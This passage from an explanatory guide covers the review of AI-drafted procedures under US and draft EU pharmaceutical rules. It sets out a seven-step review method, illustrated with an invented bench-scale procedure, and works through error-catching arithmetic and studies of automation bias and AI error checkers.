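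It is unclear whether this ban would prevent an agent from drafting a production procedure. The draft regulation gives predicting or classifying data as its example of a critical application and does not mention writing documents. On a strict reading, a mixing procedure directly affects product quality, so a language model shouldn't write it. On a looser reading, the model's text has no direct effect because nobody may use it until staff have approved it. The looser reading makes some sense because the approved version stays the same for every batch, even though a model may write a different procedure each time. However, an error that the reviewers miss will also be repeated in every batch. If the final regulation keeps the ban, it should state which reading applies.

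Two other clauses describe what human review would involve when a person makes a decision with a model's help and the company has tested the model less thoroughly because that person is involved. Clause 3.3 requires the company to describe the person's responsibility and to monitor their training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires records, which for some uses may require someone to review or test every output. Both clauses were written for the fixed models that the draft permits. For language models in non-critical work, the draft says only that companies may consider its principles where they apply.

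A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why the records matter. His client used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of deviations from its procedures. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it rated every deviation at a packaging site as low or medium, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved the ratings because each one looked reasonable, and they found the error only when they compared several months of results. This is one consultant's description of an unnamed client, but reviewers could likewise approve AI-written procedures one at a time without noticing that an agent had left the same step out of dozens of them.

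The draft's ban on language models may be dropped. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), whose inspectors are helping to revise it. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. Industry groups want to be allowed to use language models even in critical applications if they control the risks.

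In response, the agency held a workshop with outside experts on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions it set, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, show that the main points are still open. It asked how much human oversight a company still needs when software guardrails limit what a model can do, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards.

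EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft. Until the Commission adopts a final version, these clauses are a guide to what inspectors may expect and are not in force.

### Guidance for clinical trials

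European guidance on AI in clinical trials is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, regulators were still preparing a concept paper for public consultation and aimed to complete the guidance in 2027 (EMA, 2026). The guidance is meant to cover AI in clinical development generally, including applications to run trials and to market medicines, so it might not address AI-drafted procedures.

At a meeting with industry in February 2026, the regulators warned companies not to expect very detailed rules, because many questions depend on context. They added that "ultimate responsibility for compliant practices lies with sponsors and applicants", meaning the organisations that run trials or apply for approval. A hospital or company that has an agent draft instructions for a trial should therefore decide who will check them without waiting for the guidance.

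### Who signs, what they know and what they record

The American rules and the European draft differ on where companies may use language models, but they have similar requirements for the people who check the output.

| | United States, in force | European Union, draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The departments concerned, then the quality unit | Qualified staff, in non-critical work only |
| What they must know | Enough education, training or experience for the job | How the process works and what risks the AI brings |
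| What the company records | The quality unit's duties, the work as staff perform it, and deviations with reasons | The intended use, the reviewer's responsibility and the reviews |

The American requirement on knowledge comes from section 211.25 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), which covers everyone who makes, processes, packs or holds a drug but does not require the reviewer to understand language models. The European draft expects process specialists, quality staff and data scientists to work together to understand the risks. A compliance consultant quoted by NutraIngredients suggests testing whether staff can defend the "what and why" of a document themselves. Purolea's staff evidently could not have explained why the firm's procedures did not provide for validation.

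Neither section 211.22 nor section 211.100 requires a company to record that an AI wrote the first draft. It is still worth recording, along with the model version, the instructions, the documents the agent used and the changes the reviewers made. If someone later finds that an agent worked from an outdated regulation, the company can use these records to identify which other procedures may contain the same error, instead of checking them all.

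None of these rules lets a company shift its responsibility to the AI. FDA reminded Purolea's owner that she is responsible for the quality of her drugs even when she pays another company to make them. An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so using one gives her even less of an excuse. Morgan Lewis also concludes that relying on AI is no defence.

National Law Review suggests that a manufacturer could sue the agent's developer if the developer misrepresented what the product could do or failed to take proper care. A successful claim might recover some of the manufacturer's losses, but it would not excuse the manufacturer from its duties to FDA. A buyer should therefore find out what the developer promises about the product's knowledge of the regulations, and still have its own staff check that the procedures are complete.

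## How to review an AI-written procedure

A reader can easily overlook a step that a procedure leaves out. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, argues that people check a document less closely when it looks complete and professional, because the usual signs of carelessness are absent. A review therefore has to compare the draft with something other than the reviewer's sense of what sounds right. It has seven steps:

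1. List the requirements from the primary rules, before reading the draft.
2. Look for requirements that the draft leaves out.
3. Trace each number and claim to a source.
4. Check the order of the steps and the conditions for stopping.
5. Try the procedure out where a mistake can do no harm.
6. Have a qualified person approve it.
7. Monitor its use.

### A draft with three faults

Suppose the electronics shop weighs parcels on a bench scale, and an AI agent writes a procedure for checking the scale each morning. The scale, its manual and the procedure are invented.

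1. Switch the scale on and wait 10 minutes.
2. Place the 2 kg reference weight in the centre of the pan.
3. If the display shows between 1,950 and 2,050 g, write the reading in the log and use the scale.
4. If it shows anything else, label the scale "out of use" and tell the manager.

The draft cites the scale's manual and "Retail Weighing Guide 17", which doesn't exist. It is short and clear, and it covers what to do if the check fails. But it doesn't tell staff to set the empty scale to zero before adding the weight, which the manual requires, and it allows an error of 50 g, while the manual allows 5 g.

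### Comparing the draft with the rules and sources

The reviewer first lists what the procedure must contain, using the manual and any law or company rule that applies. For the scale, the list is a 10-minute warm-up, an empty pan set to zero, a 2 kg weight, a 5 g limit, a log entry and a way to take a faulty scale out of use. For drug manufacturing, BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) recommends collecting the approved source documents before the AI drafts anything. An expert then checks the draft against those documents and the process at the site.

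A reviewer who reads the draft first may assume that its four steps cover the whole job. An AI summary of the manual may have the same gap as the draft, so the reviewer should read the manual itself. A list of steps taken from the manual can also be incomplete, so someone who does the work should add anything the manual leaves unstated.

Comparing the list with the draft shows the missing step, because nothing in the draft matches "set to zero". Real agents make this mistake. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports that an agent writing procedures for automated laboratories assumed a balance didn't need zeroing. Most of the agent's errors came from making assumptions instead of asking the scientist.

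Omissions are common in other AI work too. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) found that models planning laboratory work added unnecessary steps, left out essential ones and put valid steps in the wrong order. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* counted 164 errors that an older model made when extracting information from research papers, of which 83 were omissions and only 14 were invented information. Extracting information is a different task from writing a procedure, but a reviewer who looked only for invented information would have missed most of these errors.

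Missing steps are also harder to repair than wrong values. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 laboratory procedures, each with one planted fault, with 500 procedures for each type of fault. The models had to classify each fault and correct it. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of faults the model classified correctly, and the second is the quality of its repairs, scored from 0 to 100.

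| Planted fault | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 78.4 / 38.9 | 79.6 / 39.0 |
| Wrong value or material | 79.4 / 61.2 | 72.6 / 52.6 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 54.4 / 56.2 | 48.4 / 55.3 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4 / 25.3 | 48.2 / 26.8 |

Both models could usually tell that a step was missing, but they were much worse at restoring it than at correcting a wrong value. A wrong value is at least in the place where the correction belongs. Every procedure contained a fault, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would object to a sound one. Two other models graded the repairs, and experts checked a sample of the grades.

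The reviewer has to trace the numbers to the manual to find the wrong value. The manual limits the error to 5 g, but the draft allows 50 g. A reader would probably accept 50 g because it is only 2.5% of the reference weight and sounds strict enough for parcels. The reviewer can find the invented reference the same way, because a search for the guide and its publisher turns up nothing. The claims the draft attributes to the guide may still be true, so the reviewer should look for a real source before deleting them.

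Advice can be wrong even when its citation is correct. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, experts compared an AI system's advice with Kenya's protocols for newborn care in 118 scenarios. They rated the advice correct in 88, partly correct in 18 and incorrect in 12, but rated the citation correct in 113. At least 25 of the 30 flawed recommendations came with a correct citation. Most discrepancies in dosing and fluids came from adjusting for the weight of extremely premature babies. So a reviewer should redo each calculation as well as look up the numbers that go into it.

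The reviewer checks the order of the steps by working backwards from the result, identifying what must already be true before each step and which earlier step makes it true. Step 2 of the draft needs a scale that reads zero when empty, and no earlier step ensures that, so this check gives the reviewer a second chance to catch the omission. Reading forwards is less effective because each sentence seems to follow from the one before.

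The procedure also has to state when to stop and what to do next. Step 4 of the scale draft does this, but with the wrong limit. AI advice sometimes leaves such limits out. In *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, five models each answered 42 questions about recovering from hip surgery, and 11 of the 210 answers failed a safety criterion. Most of the 11 omitted a safety limit or didn't adapt it enough to the patient. All 11 were responses to the same three questions, so a reviewer who sampled only answers to other questions would have missed these failures.

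### Trying it out, approving it and monitoring it

Someone who did not write or review the draft should follow it exactly, on a scale that the shop isn't using. The trial has to include an abnormal case, such as an empty scale that doesn't read zero. If the empty scale already reads zero, the trial will succeed even if the draft leaves out the zeroing step.

Suppose a scale reads 12 g when empty and 2,012 g with the reference weight on it. Under the draft's 50 g limit, the scale passes, and the shop weighs every parcel 12 g too heavy. If the reviewer has corrected the limit to 5 g but not noticed the missing step, the scale fails, and the shop takes it out of use when it only needed zeroing. A careful reader could find each fault separately and still not see that the wrong limit hid the missing step.

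If a real trial would be dangerous or expensive, staff can walk through the procedure with the power off, use harmless materials or run a simulation. *PRISM* (2026), which refines laboratory procedures by simulation, notes that most evaluations of AI-written procedures still rely on expert reading. But a trial can't replace tracing the numbers, because an accurate scale passes under either limit.

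The person who approves the procedure should know the work well enough to do it without the document, and should have the authority to reject it. They need the final text, the list of requirements, the sources, the corrections and the trial results. In some industries, the law also determines who must approve it.

Expertise matters because a procedure can cite real references and still be poor. In *Updating CMV protocols in lung transplant patients*, a hospital used Microsoft's Copilot to draft a protocol for preventing an infection after transplants. Copilot invented no references, but its protocol was so cautious that patients would have taken drugs for longer than the evidence supports. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity* compared exercise programmes for orthopaedic patients written by experts, by novices with AI help, and by AI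 alone. AI help improved the structure of the novices' programmes, but the experts' programmes still got the best ratings, especially for safety and for how the exercises progressed.

Once the procedure is in use, the shop should check the log for drifting readings and for steps that staff skip or add. If everyone wipes the pan before weighing, the procedure is probably missing that step. These checks are needed because a reviewer can't foresee, before approving the procedure, how busy staff will use it or whether the shop will buy a different scale next year.

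Changing one step can also make another step wrong. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on this with 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published procedures. The score depends on whether the answer deals with the later steps that the change affects. A reviewer should recheck every step that depends on the changed one.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a draft contains n errors, and a reviewer catches each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, n(1 − p) errors remain, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − pⁿ. With ten errors and an 80% chance of catching each, two remain on average, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

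If a second reviewer is equally good and works independently, an error survives only if both miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The average number of surviving errors falls to 0.4, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. A third such reviewer would lower that chance to 8%.

Reviewers are seldom fully independent. If one of the ten errors comes from an outdated manual that both reviewers use, neither can catch it. At least one error is then certain to survive, and an average of 1.36 survive (1 + 9 × 0.04). The same problem arises if both reviewers consult the AI assistant that wrote the draft, because it is likely to approve its own omission both times.

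*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a simulation program from a published paper. The paper had left a term out of an equation, and the program left it out too. Comparing the program with the paper would not have revealed the error. The developers found it only through extensive testing and a human review that deliberately looked for faults.

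Even reviewers who share nothing may miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose a procedure contains five wrong values and five missing steps, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each wrong value and a 65% chance of catching each missing step. The average is still 80%, but two reviewers leave 0.63 errors on average, and the chance that at least one error survives is 49%, compared with 34% if every error had an 80% chance of being caught. Giving the reviewers different tasks helps more than having both do the same reading. One could build the list of requirements from the rules while the other traces the numbers.

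Two reviewers who keep separate lists can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one reviewer finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. They have found ten different errors, so about two remain. If the reviewers rely on the same source, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

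The 80% in these examples is an assumption. A company can measure its own rate by planting errors, including missing steps, in copies of old procedures and counting how many its reviewers find.

### How well people catch an AI's errors

The best experiments come from medicine, where clinicians decide whether to accept an AI's diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

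Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

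Every group in this trial used AI, so the difference between groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the right advice that the other group had. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a comparison without AI. Wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were with no AI advice. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, reviewers may be especially likely to trust a procedure whose sources they can't easily check.

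Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to accept wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures are good evidence that the effect exists, but real systems may be wrong less often, so its size in practice is less certain.

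References can make people more trusting. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

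The AI's wrong answers were more dangerous when they seemed well supported. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no cited source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Still, committing to an answer first evidently didn't protect the physicians enough. A reviewer whose list disagrees with the draft should resolve the disagreement by checking the primary source, not by judging how convincing the draft's reference looks.

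Other evidence suggests that seeing the AI's advice first isn't always harmful. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI on diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The case for listing requirements first therefore rests mainly on how hard it is to notice omissions, not on trial evidence about the order.

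Two studies found less cause for concern. One, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found that pathologists' accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) after they saw an AI's diagnosis. That total is low largely because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. In 12 of those, or one in ten, the study attributed the harm to pathologists adopting the AI's mistake.

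*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in real consultations had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

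All these experiments concern advice about individual patients, whom a clinician can assess directly. None tested people reviewing a written procedure. Their results make a similar weakness likely in such reviews, but we can't get the value of p from them.

### What novices achieved with a model's help

A procedure can also fail because its users can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks without technical instruction. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

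The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models got further, with more of its members reaching 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A combined estimate, calculated after the trial, put success on a typical task at 1.4 times the rate without models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

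Detailed written advice doesn't guarantee that a beginner can do the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated online videos as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills are hard to convey in text. The person who tests a new procedure should therefore have the same training as its future users, since an expert may supply a missing step from habit without noticing.

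The trial compared two ways of finding guidance. People without models could still read human-written instructions on the web, and nobody received a reviewed procedure. The trial therefore didn't compare good guidance with none, and it doesn't show that written procedures are useless. It also can't show how much newer models would help.

### AI checkers as a supplement

An AI checker is cheap and doesn't get tired during a long review. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained one to find errors in short laboratory procedures and compared it with general models on 2,649 procedures, about half of which contained errors. The table shows the percentage of faulty procedures each checker flagged and the percentage of sound ones it flagged by mistake.

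| Checker | Faulty procedures flagged | Sound procedures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 79.6 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 75.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6 | 9.5 |

False alarms matter more when most drafts are sound. If 20 of 100 drafts are faulty, BioPRM would flag about 16 of the faulty drafts and 7 or 8 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 would flag 15 faulty drafts and 40 sound ones. Staff who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them. BioPRM was trained on the same kind of planted errors that the test contained, so its lead may be smaller on errors that arise naturally.

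BioPRM was weakest on steps that relied on something no earlier step had provided, where it correctly identified only 49% of the errors. It labels only the steps that are present, so it can detect a missing step only when a later step depends on it. A clean result from a checker is therefore poor evidence that the scale procedure is complete. Shao and colleagues say that BioPRM's scores do not replace expert review.

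*LabCompiler* reports similar results for natural errors. Li and colleagues tested their system on 259 procedures containing mistakes made by student teams. When it could consult notes from earlier repairs, the system named the right type of error in 76.8% of the procedures, but its repairs scored only 55.5 out of 100. It is more useful for pointing out problems than for correcting them unsupervised.

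A randomised trial offers some direct evidence that AI checkers help people. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of accuracy ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the ratings and the note together, so either may have produced the gain.

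Suppose an AI checker catches half of the errors that one human reviewer misses in the ten-error draft. On average, one error remains instead of two, and the chance that at least one survives falls from 89% to 65%. A second independent person instead of the checker would lower it to 34%. It is best to use a model from a different family than the one that wrote the draft and to give it the primary documents. It is also best to run it after the human reviewers have finished their own lists, because they may stop looking if it reports no errors.

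### When a lighter review is enough

Instructions for arranging the shop's window don't need all seven review steps. ICH Q9(R1), the pharmaceutical industry's risk guideline, says the effort should match the risk. BioPharm International says an outline for internal training, for example, may need less review than a record that controls production, but adds that low risk doesn't cancel a legal duty.

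In the ten-error example, a second reviewer removes 1.6 errors on average, so a $60 review is worthwhile if an average error would cost more than $37.50. A crooked window display costs less than that, and anyone can fix it in a minute. A scale that overweighs every parcel may cost much more, because the losses add up for months before anyone notices.

Ratings of AI-written documents give some support for a lighter approach to review. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, an agent wrote ten laboratory procedures from videos of researchers explaining their work as they did it. Human raters gave the procedures an average of 4.1 out of 5 for qualities such as completeness and accuracy. The agent had less to invent because the videos showed what people had done.

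AI-written documents can have few errors on average while some still contain a serious one. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, experts checked plain-language versions of cancer specialists' recommendations and found errors in only 16% of the paragraphs they annotated. But 20% of the documents written by one method, and 40% of those written by another, contained at least one critical error.

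For low-risk work, it is reasonable to drop the second reviewer and the formal approval but still trace the numbers and try the procedure once. A company that wants to extend this lighter review to riskier documents should wait for a long run of good drafts, because 30 in a row without a serious error are still compatible with a true rate of serious errors of nearly one in ten.
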